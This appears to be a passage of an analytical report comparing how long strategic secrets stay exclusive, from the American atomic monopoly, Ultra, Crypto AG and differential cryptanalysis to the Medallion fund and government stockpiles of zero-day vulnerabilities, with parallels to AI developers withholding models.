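Powell's argument that a state may fight before its advantage disappears applied to the United States from the day of the Trinity test. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), which Kenneth Blackwell reviews in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester examined why the United States did not start such a war. He listed Groves, LeMay, Winston Churchill and the mathematician John von Neumann among those who advocated preventive war, but he found few who did so publicly.

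The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the most carefully argued case for threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and he would have carried out the threat. He reasoned that a nuclear war in which only one side had the weapons would be terrible, but less terrible than a later war in which both did. The Department of Defense's *Historical Trends on Preemption* describes a related argument, that other countries should have attacked Hitler's Germany before it was ready and that the same logic applied to Stalin.

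Quester argues that the United States did not attack because a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also doubted that victory would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons for good. A simpler explanation is that the United States had a dozen bombs and no reliable way to deliver them, so it could hardly have disarmed the Soviet Union and would probably have lost Western Europe in the attempt. This may be enough to explain American restraint in 1946 or 1947, but it works less well for later years. The Department of Energy counts 841 American weapons in 1952, when the Soviet arsenal was far smaller, and the United States still did not attack. Some of the restraint therefore probably came from moral and political limits, as Quester argues, although by then the Soviets could also have retaliated against American allies.

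The mistaken forecasts may have helped to keep the peace, because a government that expected its monopoly to last until 1953 had little reason to start a war in 1948. Truman's government had also tried to negotiate. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, but Molotov dismissed it as a way to secure "a veiled monopoly for the United States". After the plan failed, according to American Scientist, nobody in Washington thought further talks with Moscow would be useful.

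### Few users and many builders

The United States government formally held the bomb, but very few people in it had any say over its use. Truman kept the weapons out of military hands in peacetime and reserved the decision to use them for himself. McMahon, who had written the law that governed the bomb, did not know how many bombs the country had. In a 1949 speech described in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he asked whether there were five, fifty or five hundred, and complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew.

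The Soviet Union could fear the bomb without any company, household or foreign government adopting it, so slow diffusion offered no protection against the power it gave the United States. But the United States faced its own delays in putting the bomb to use, much as factory owners did with electricity. It had to repair reactors, train assembly teams, find bases and teach its bomber crews to hit a target, and it was still doing so when the Soviet test ended the monopoly.

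## Secret codebreaking and cryptography, from Ultra to Crypto AG

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, which is secret information the receiver needs to unscramble it. Codebreakers try to read the message without being given the key. When they succeed, the people using the cipher usually don't notice and keep using it. Secrets in this field have therefore tended to last much longer than the 49 months of the American atomic monopoly.

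| Secret | Holder gained it | Others found it independently | Exclusivity period | Public learned of it | Years hidden from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra, the British reading of Enigma and other ciphers | 1940 | No known German discovery in the war | At least 5 years | 1974 | 34 |
| Public-key cryptography | 1970 (idea), 1973 (working method) | 1976, 1977 | 6 and 4 years | 1997 | 27 |
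| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years | 1994 | 20 |
| Crypto AG's weakened cipher machines | 1970 | 1974, for one machine | 4 years for that machine | 2020 | 50 |

### How the Allies hid Ultra

The German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, an electrical cipher machine with rotating wheels. Polish mathematicians worked out how to read it in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, an estate north of London, began reading wartime Enigma messages in early 1940. "Ultra" came to mean the intelligence from Enigma and other high-level enemy ciphers.

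The Germans could have shut off this source by changing their machines. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a version of Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley Park could read almost none of their messages for about ten months. The navy made this change without knowing that the British had broken the older version, and would presumably have gone further if it had known.

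The Allies therefore limited who saw Ultra and what they could do with it. The U.S. War Department (1943) agreed with the British codebreakers to exchange all their methods and results, but to pass the results to commanders in the field only through special channels. According to *Ultra (cryptography)*, a liaison officer usually showed the commander a summary, stayed while he read it, then took it back and destroyed it. The British also attributed decoded messages to Boniface, an invented master spy with a network of agents across Germany, according to doc.surf's *Ultra cryptography*. Before attacking a supply convoy that Ultra had located, they often sent a reconnaissance plane over it, so that the enemy would think the plane had found it.

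Suppose that acting on a decoded message would gain g, that the action has a probability p of alerting the enemy, and that the secret would otherwise bring future benefits worth V. Acting is worthwhile only if g is greater than p × V. If V is 1,000 and p is 2%, the action must gain more than 20. A cover story such as the plane reduces p, so the holder can use the secret more often. Fear of exposure restrains a holder who wants to exploit a secret for years, but it does little to restrain one who could settle the whole contest with a single use, because that holder has no future benefits to protect.

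Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that Ultra shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. Both estimates assume that the Allies would not have ended the war with atomic bombs. Ultra helped only where the Allies had the forces to act on it. In May 1941 the British commander in Crete knew much of the German plan for an airborne landing but still lost the island. Exploiting Ultra took a large organisation, with around 9,000 people working at Bletchley Park by early 1945, but it did not require anyone outside the Allied forces to adopt anything.

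### Public-key cryptography, found twice

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and the receiver need the same key, so an army has to deliver keys safely to every unit. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the two sides did not need to share a key. The receiver could publish one key for scrambling messages and keep a different one private for unscrambling them. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* calls Ellis's scheme thoroughly impractical, since it relied on large tables, but it proved that encryption without a shared key was possible.

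Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, essentially the same one that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, now known as RSA. In an example with tiny numbers, the receiver picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily find the secret exponent, 7. The product can be public because, when the primes are hundreds of digits long, it is very hard to work them out from it.

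In 1974 a third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a very similar method in 1976 without knowing about the British work, as the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, confirms in *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997, when the cryptographer Matt Blaze alerted a mailing list to its account in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ's papers ran from 1970 to 1987 and that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

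GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its lead. The open version of public-key cryptography became the foundation of most security protocols in regular use on the internet, and it was valuable because millions of people and companies adopted it. GCHQ had the idea six years earlier but did not spread it, so the diffusion argument fits this case well. According to LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists*, the agency kept quiet to hide how closely it was working with the NSA, so its secrecy may not have been about the mathematics.

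### The attack that IBM kept quiet

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the data from its cash machines. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known since 1974 about a powerful attack, which it called the T attack and outsiders now call differential cryptanalysis.

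DES scrambles a block of 64 bits (ones and zeros) in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round it combines bits of the message with bits of the key and feeds the results into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. The combining operation, written ⊕, gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. An attacker without the key soon can't work out how the message bits have changed, because key bits affect the input to every S-box.

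Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by following the difference between two messages instead. If a and b are parts of the two messages and k is the part of the key combined with both, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out of the difference, so the attacker knows how the two inputs to an S-box differ without knowing either input. S-boxes also turn certain input differences into certain output differences unusually often. In one DES S-box, 32 pairs of inputs have the difference 110100. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would come from two of those pairs, but 0010 comes from eight. The attacker predicts a likely chain of such differences through the rounds and gets the target machine to encrypt a great many pairs of messages. When the two encrypted versions of a pair differ as predicted, the attacker can start to work out bits of the key.

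IBM designed the S-boxes so that no input difference leads to the same output difference for more than 8 of its 32 pairs. This gives an attacker at most about a one-in-four chance of predicting the output difference at each S-box where the messages differ. IBM also connected the rounds so that a small difference spreads, reaching at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. In the best attack, the attacker has to predict twelve rounds, or about 19 S-boxes, and the odds of getting them all right are roughly 1 in 275 billion. The attack is even harder in practice, since Eli Biham and Adi Shamir estimated that it would take about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, all encrypted on the victim's own machine.

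After discussions with the NSA, IBM did not publish the reasons for its design. Coppersmith writes that publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so weakened the American lead over other countries in cryptography. Many outsiders suspected that the unexplained S-boxes contained a deliberate weakness, but they were in fact designed to defend against this technique. A private company had kept a discovery secret for national security, a choice that AI developers also faced in 2026 with their unpublished findings on encryption.

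Even defensive use of the secret left clues, because the S-boxes were public and researchers worked out several of the design rules from them. *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the American standards agency NIST, credits DES with doing more than anything else to stimulate the study of codebreaking, because it gave people an algorithm to study. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas that had been kept secret to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Biham and Shamir began their own work that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining the method, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed.

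The NSA may have spent those years reading messages in ciphers whose designers did not know about the attack. If so, it gained a lot from a secret that did not need to be widely adopted. However, the public record does not seem to show which ciphers, if any, the NSA broke this way.

### Selling weak machines to governments

Crypto AG, a Swiss company founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, sold cipher machines to governments. It had helped American intelligence informally since the 1950s. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $7 million, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. They hid their ownership behind a Liechtenstein law firm and shares that carried no owner's name. Only a select few employees knew who owned the company, according to *Operation Rubicon* by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring. The CIA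 bought out the Germans in 1994.

For most of the machines, the NSA supplied a scrambling method that looked random from outside but had a weakness the agency could exploit with enough computing power. These machines did not transmit their keys or contain an obvious trapdoor, so a customer could test one thoroughly and find nothing wrong. A rival who suspected the weakness would still need expertise and probably large computers to use it.

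Crypto AG at one point supplied 80 to 90% of the world market for cipher equipment. In 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and Crypto Museum estimates that without the company the figure would have been 29% or less. In 1988 the Americans decoded 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90% of Iran's total. When they invaded Panama in 1989, they learned from decoded messages that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy. This power depended on wide adoption by the governments being spied on, since each one that bought a weak machine increased the advantage of the two agencies that owned the company.

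Customers repeatedly found flaws. By 1976 the Italians and the Egyptians had discovered that one model was weak, and Crypto AG fitted an improved version that the NSA could still read. After losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982, Argentina learned that American and British intelligence had broken its ciphers. Crypto AG's mathematician, Kjell-Ove Widman, who secretly worked with the agencies, flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an old voice scrambler. The Argentines kept buying from Crypto AG. They had no easy way to tell a deliberate weakness from an honest mistake, and most competing suppliers were also under Western influence.

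The Americans sometimes put the secret at risk by using the messages they decoded. In 1986 President Reagan publicly cited Libyan messages as proof that Libya had ordered the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. Iranian officials then questioned Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, about the security of the machines. Iran arrested him on a visit in 1992 and held him for nine months, though the CIA concluded that Iran probably did so to exchange him for an Iranian prisoner. Bühler had not known who owned the company, but he came home suspicious and talked to the press.

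Swiss investigators looked into the operation twice without exposing it. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, describes how a former head of research told the federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned the company and weakened its machines. Army specialists did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, and a year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. After Bühler's return, the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could report any alleged tampering, and the police closed the case in 1995 without identifying the owners.

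From autumn 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service had reliable information about the company's ownership and its weak machines, but it told the police it had no evidence that foreign agencies were behind the company. The service also wanted to read the messages encrypted on those machines. Successive defence ministers did not know about this. The public found out only in February 2020, after journalists obtained an internal history written by the American agencies.

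### Rivals who find a secret and victims who don't

Outside researchers matched GCHQ's working method in four years, whereas Crypto AG's customers kept buying weak machines for decades. This is partly because the university researchers knew what problem they wanted to solve. Companies needed to communicate securely without exchanging keys first, and a researcher who found a method could test and publish it. A government with a weakened cipher machine may not know it has a problem. If it suspects one, it has to work out whether a spy is reading its messages or whether the cause is a leak, a careless clerk or bad luck. With only four cases, other differences could also account for the gap, but this explanation is plausible.

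A second party that discovers a weakness doesn't always help the victims. When the Argentine navy found the flaw in its machines in 1979, it wanted to use it against neighbouring countries and have Crypto AG promise not to warn them. The Swiss intelligence service did much the same in 1993. In both cases exclusive access had ended, but most of the victims were no safer, and one more party could read their messages. Governments that hoard software flaws create a similar danger, since another state that finds the same flaw may also prefer to exploit it. Academic researchers like Biham and Shamir were different because they gained by publishing.

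Open research also reduced the value of Crypto AG long before its exposure. In 1979 one of its engineers, Jürg Spörndli, found that an attacker could break its main product with just 100 characters of known text. He probably made the discovery after attending a seminar by Hellman. By the late 1980s the NSA was finding it harder to design weak ciphers that would survive academic scrutiny, and some countries had begun to build their own machines.

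### The secrets missing from the record

At the start of 1974, hardly anyone outside the intelligence services knew about any of these four secrets. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, had revealed the breaking of Enigma in a book the year before, but it sold badly. David Kahn's long 1967 history of codebreaking listed no Western success against the machine. Then F. W. Winterbotham, a former Royal Air Force officer, published *The Ultra Secret*, and historians had to reconsider much of what they believed about the war. The historian Harold Deutsch was astonished by how little they had speculated about Allied codebreaking until then.

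GCHQ and IBM disclosed their discoveries only after other people had made them independently, so a discovery that nobody repeats may stay hidden indefinitely. Disclosure also depends on whether documents survive. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation called it a stroke of luck that the Swiss intelligence service had kept its Crypto AG files, and gave no assurance that comparable records of other operations exist. For years, Swiss agencies had destroyed papers from their dealings with foreign services, in some cases against the rules.

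## Secret trading algorithms and the Medallion fund

Jim Simons, a former Cold War codebreaker, founded the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies. Its Medallion fund uses computers to find faint patterns in market prices and trade on them. Renaissance could have sold these methods or used them to manage other people's money for a fee, but it has kept them almost entirely for its own staff. According to The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry*, Medallion has earned $100 billion in trading profits since 1988, mostly for employees.

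### Returns from 1988 to 2018

The journalist Gregory Zuckerman revealed the fund's results in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. From 1988 to 2018, Medallion returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.1% after fees. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the fund never had a losing year before fees and had only one after fees.

Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for an explanation of these returns in a paper called "Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?" but found no convincing one. Whyte (2020) describes his comparisons in *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches ... Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*. At Medallion's returns before fees, $100 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, compared with $1,910 in American shares. Even an investor who always knew a month ahead whether shares would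 beat government bills would have finished with only $331,288.

The number of trades probably explains part of Medallion's returns. The fund holds thousands of positions at a time, none for more than a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that it was right on 50.75% of its trades. A trader who wins or loses $1,000 on each trade and is right that often gains an average of $15 a trade. Over 100 trades the expected gain is $1,500, but luck typically moves the result by about $10,000 either way, so a loss is quite likely. Over a million independent trades the expected gain is $15 million and luck typically moves the result by only about $1 million, so a loss is almost impossible. Real trades are not fully independent, but the fund's steady results are consistent with this explanation. Those steady results also let the fund borrow cheaply to make larger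 trades, which Zuckerman thinks people overlook when they try to explain its returns.

### How Renaissance kept its methods secret

Renaissance employed about 300 people in the 2010s, many of them mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. Their contracts bind them to secrecy (PWL Capital, 2020), but their pay probably mattered more. Renaissance closed Medallion to outside investors in 1993, so working there became almost the only way to invest in it. The fees gave people another reason to stay. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, write that everyone with money in the fund pays the fees, including former employees, while current employees share the proceeds. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that hedge funds usually lose their ideas when people leave, and that few people left Renaissance.

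In 2003 Renaissance sued two physicists who had left for the hedge fund company Millennium Management, accusing them of taking its secrets. According to Zuckerman's book, Millennium eventually agreed to dismiss them and pay Renaissance $20 million.

Suing to protect a secret can also expose it. In April 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued Millennium and two former employees over a strategy that had earned it about $1 billion the year before. Lawyers accidentally revealed at a hearing that the strategy involved Indian options, contracts to buy or sell at a set price. The parties settled that December, but press reports of the case had already prompted India's market regulator to examine Jane Street's trading. In July 2025 the regulator temporarily barred the firm from the market and accused it of manipulating prices, which Jane Street denied.

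No rival is known to have matched Medallion's returns over a comparable period, so its exclusivity period has lasted more than three decades. Harvey expects others to work out its algorithms eventually. A competitor could find some of the same patterns without matching the fund's overall returns, and neither firm would necessarily know.

### Why the profits did not compound

Medallion could not reinvest all its profits at 66% a year and soon own most of the world's shares, because its trades move prices. Suppose the fund knows that a share is about to rise by 1%, but each $1 million it buys raises the average price it pays by 0.1%. If it buys $5 million, it keeps about half of the rise and makes roughly $25,000. If it buys $10 million, it pays the full 1% extra and makes nothing. A better algorithm may find more such opportunities, but having more money does not increase the profit available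 from each one.

Renaissance therefore paid out profits to keep the fund small. Guo and Liu, using figures from Zuckerman's book, put its size at about $5.2 billion from 2002 to 2009 and about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. Two hypothetical funds that each start with $10 billion and earn 70% every year show the effect of a cap. One reinvests its profits, while the other pays them out and stays at $10 billion. The capped fund's totals include the profits it has paid out.

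| Years | Capped at $10 billion | Everything reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| 5 | $45 billion | $142 billion |
| 10 | $80 billion | $2 trillion |
| 17 | $129 billion | $83 trillion |

The capped fund earns a fixed $7 billion a year. After 17 years, the uncapped fund would be worth more than the whole American stock market was at the end of 2020, which Guo and Liu put at $51 trillion. They estimate that Medallion's true compound return from 1988 to 2018 was 31.8% a year before fees, about half the figure calculated by assuming that each year's profit was reinvested. Cornell's $398.7 million therefore measures skill, but no investor could have earned that sum.

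The exact limit is harder to identify. After Medallion doubled in size, its average annual return fell only from 81% to 72%, and exceptional results in 2007 and 2008 had raised the earlier average considerably. Renaissance may have stopped expanding the fund before the extra money reduced returns much. The funds it runs for outsiders use different strategies and do far worse. In 2018 two of them gained 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion gained 76%. Renaissance would have had a strong reason to use Medallion's methods on much larger sums if it could have.

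### Published signals and races for speed

Trading signals tend to lose value once other people know about them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 signals that academics had found to predict share returns. Between the end of the original study's data and its publication, when few investors could have known about the signal, returns were on average 26% lower than in the original study. After publication, they were 58% lower than in the original study.

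The first fall is an upper limit on how much of the original result was a fluke, since researchers who test many signals will find some that worked by chance. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining fall to investors who read the research. McLean told Fortune (2012), when the work was still a draft, that these investors' trades bring prices closer to what the shares are worth and leave less profit for the next trader. Returns fell most for shares that are easy and cheap to trade. A secret signal avoids this kind of decay unless a rival finds it independently and trades on it.

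High-frequency traders compete over opportunities that they all know about. When the price of a share rises on one exchange, offers to sell it on another are briefly out of date. Traders race to buy at the old price before the firm that made the offer cancels it. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using 2.2 billion messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. The messages included failed attempts, so the researchers could also identify the losers. Each of the largest British shares had about one race a minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume.

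Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. A tiny lead in speed can decide a race, as in a contest with a very high m, but the average prize was only about half the smallest step by which a price can move. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at stake in these races across the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year. Medallion alone earned more than that a year on average in the 2010s. Firms in these races also have to keep buying faster equipment to defend their share, whereas Renaissance could use a good pattern for as long as nobody else found it.

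### From trading profits to political donations

Medallion gave its owners money but no power to command anyone, and some of them spent part of the money on politics. Mercer gave about $22.5 million in disclosed donations to Republican candidates and groups for the 2016 elections, around a third of one percent of Medallion's trading profit that year. He also invested in the news site Breitbart and the political data company Cambridge Analytica.

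More than half of the $22.5 million went to a group supporting Ted Cruz, who lost the Republican nomination to Donald Trump. The Mercers then backed Trump. In August 2016 Steve Bannon, who ran Breitbart, and Kellyanne Conway, who had led the pro-Cruz group, took over his campaign. The family's money had clearly bought it access to people near the centre of power. It is much harder to show that the money changed the result of an election on which all sides spent a total of about $6.5 billion. Simons was one of the largest donors to the Democrats, so Medallion's profits supported both parties.

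Renaissance fired David Magerman, a researcher who had strongly objected to Mercer's politics, and he sued. According to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, the company settled by giving him access to Medallion.

### When using a model pays better than selling it

An AI developer whose model could predict prices would face much the same choice as Renaissance. Suppose the model would earn $8 billion a year for one trading firm, but only $2 billion a year in total for ten firms competing over the same trades. The ten firms together would pay at most $2 billion a year for it, so the developer would make more by trading itself or selling to only one firm. Developers therefore have the most reason to keep capabilities that bring gains relative to rivals, and to sell those, such as writing software, that bring absolute gains to many customers.

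Market capacity limits the value of keeping such a model. Medallion earned about $7 billion a year from 2010 to 2018. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* cites an estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps over 70% of its revenue after the cost of running them. At 70%, a developer would need about $10 billion of sales to earn as much as Medallion did in a year. But a firm that trades in many markets can make far more than Medallion. Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* reports that Jane Street made $10.3 billion in profit in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI lost $6.95 billion.

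Trading is only one way to use a model privately. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup, and that several developers with equal models should compete by selling products built on them. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its newest model and build products that its competitors cannot yet match. Keeping the model would probably eliminate much of the developer's income from selling access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea, calling concentrated power over AI "a terrifying thing". But a developer could keep some of that income by selling an older model and withholding only the newest. It could also use its best model for AI research instead of earning money from it directly.

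No leading developer has publicly said it trades for profit using a model it withholds from customers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, has even published the weights of its main models. The closest successors to Medallion are trading firms that train models for their own use. Jane Street has bought $6 billion of computing power from the cloud company CoreWeave, and its competitor Hudson River Trading trains models in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain. According to Blockworks, models from OpenAI and Anthropic are not good enough at turning years of market data into a price prediction for the next two minutes. Large models are also slow. Some of Jane Street's strategies must respond in under 100 billionths of a second, and an advanced language model might take a million times longer.

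Other funds rent the same models as everyone else. Situational Awareness, a fund run by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was spending $23 million a year on Claude in late October 2026 and later cut this to $18 million, according to Duprey's *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (2026). The fund lost 65% of its value in the third quarter. That loss is weak evidence about Claude's ability to pick shares, because the fund had borrowed up to four times its own capital and had to sell when AI shares fell. It was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Anthropic is also working with Millennium on an AI risk analyst, according to *千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

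AI models have mostly lost money in public trading contests so far, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). These contests tend to be short, and they have to use live markets because a model tested on past prices may already know what happened. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, is more hopeful about using models to help with research, since they have become much better at mathematics. But funds that rent similar models may discover the same patterns and crowd into the same trades within hours, a risk that the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 raises in *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*. A trading firm would then need something its competitors could not rent, such as private data or a model of its own.

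## Stockpiles of undisclosed software vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something on a computer that its owner did not intend, such as reading files or taking control. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is one unknown to those who could fix it, so called because the developer has had zero days to work on a repair, or patch. A secret vulnerability can become worthless once the developer learns of it.

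The holder of a zero-day can get into even a carefully run network, because its defenders have no patch to install. Once the developer releases a patch, the flaw stops working on every computer that installs it. The flaw keeps some value after that, since many owners take months to update, but they are rarely the well-defended targets that a government most wants to reach. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) points out that a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Releasing one therefore endangers people who are slow to update until they install it.

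If a second party finds an undisclosed flaw and also keeps it secret, the first holder can still use it. But the first holder's own country probably runs the same software, so the second party could attack its hospitals and ministries, and the first holder has no way of knowing that they are exposed. Governments deciding whether to keep a flaw secret therefore need to estimate the rediscovery rate, the share of secretly held flaws that someone else finds independently within a year.

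### How long secret flaws last

The best data on a private stockpile come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017). They obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. They believed the collection resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. For each exploit, they checked whether anyone else had since made the underlying flaw public.

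The study estimated lifetimes for the 127 exploits with good enough dates. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so it used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from the flaw's discovery, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than 18 months, and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software clearly predicted which would last. BUSBY typically took 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so it could use most of them for years.

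Ablon and Bogart considered a holder who threw out the dead exploits once a year. In the median year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the stock. The figure was under 1% for a holder who did this every 90 days, and 40% for one who waited the full 14 years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris found a higher rate of rediscovery in *Taking Stock* (2017). They examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%. Among the three larger programs, it ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. The paper's first version put the overall rate at 15 to 20%, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They lowered it after learning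 that Google's automatic testing system had created some of the duplicate reports for Chrome.

The two studies' results differ mainly because they measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted how often people who report the flaws they find, often for a reward, found the same ones. These people may use the same tools on the same popular programs. Ablon and Bogart measured how often such people found flaws that a private group, BUSBY, had found and kept secret. BUSBY selected flaws for use in operations and may have found them by methods that outsiders rarely used. Around 60% of its exploits were for closed-source software, whereas Herr and colleagues studied open-source programs.

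Both studies also have weaknesses. Herr and colleagues could observe a second discovery only before the patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw again after that. Their figures are therefore probably too low for the programs they studied. They objected that RAND's sample was small and that nobody else could check it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises a problem with both studies. A government most wants to know whether a hostile intelligence service has found the same flaw, but such a service would not publish it.

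### How fast a stockpile shrinks

If a holder starts with N flaws and loses a constant share r of those remaining each year, it has N × (1 − r)^t left after t years. The table applies this formula to 1,000 flaws.

| Yearly loss | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median year) | 943 | 889 | 746 | 556 |
| 13.5% (implied by RAND's average lifetime) | 865 | 748 | 484 | 235 |
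| 21.9% (Android) | 781 | 610 | 291 | 84 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 500 | 250 | 31 | 1 |

Nobody has measured a rate of 50%. It illustrates what could happen if many people used AI to search the same software.

The second row is there because RAND's two main findings do not fit together well. At a steady loss of 5.7% a year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, but RAND found an average of 6.9. This is probably partly because 5.7% describes a typical year, while a few bad years can account for most of the losses. The yearly calculation also included exploits whose status was unclear. For planning over several years, 13.5% seems a safer annual decay rate for a stockpile than the often-quoted 5.7%.

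The formula treats each loss as a separate event, which matters much more to a holder who keeps spares. Suppose an agency has ten flaws in one browser and needs only one of them to work. Even if each flaw has a 50% chance of being lost within a year, the chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand, provided the losses are independent. They won't be independent if the browser's developer searches the whole program at once, because one thorough search could lead to a single update that fixes all ten.

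### EternalBlue, from the NSA to WannaCry

Besides independent discovery, a secret flaw can be lost when an exploit for it leaks. EternalBlue was an exploit that the NSA built for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Who they were and how they got the tools is still not publicly known. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

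On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began using EternalBlue to spread between Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding payment to restore them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. A patch had been available for two months, but many owners had not installed it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, attackers whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which caused around $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) treats the two attacks as a harm of letting governments keep flaws for spying.

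The NSA could use EternalBlue without anyone else adopting it, but only against targets that ran Windows, much as the CIA needed governments to buy Crypto AG's machines. Once the exploit was public, the United States and its allies were vulnerable because they used Windows widely too. North Korea got a finished exploit and, unlike the Soviet Union when it built the bomb, did not need to build factories. WannaCry, which used the exploit, appeared four weeks after the leak.

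A holder can also reveal an exploit by using it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack. The Allies protected Ultra by limiting how often they acted on it, and the holder of an exploit has the same reason to limit its use. Unlike Ultra, an exploit also leaves traces on the victim's computer that the victim can copy.

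### Disclosure rules in the United States and China

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws it finds. The White House published the rules in November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce and Homeland Security as well as intelligence agencies. The board considers how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do with it and how useful it is for intelligence. It then either tells the developer about the flaw or keeps it secret, and every year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret. Some flaws never reach the board because agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can exempt them.

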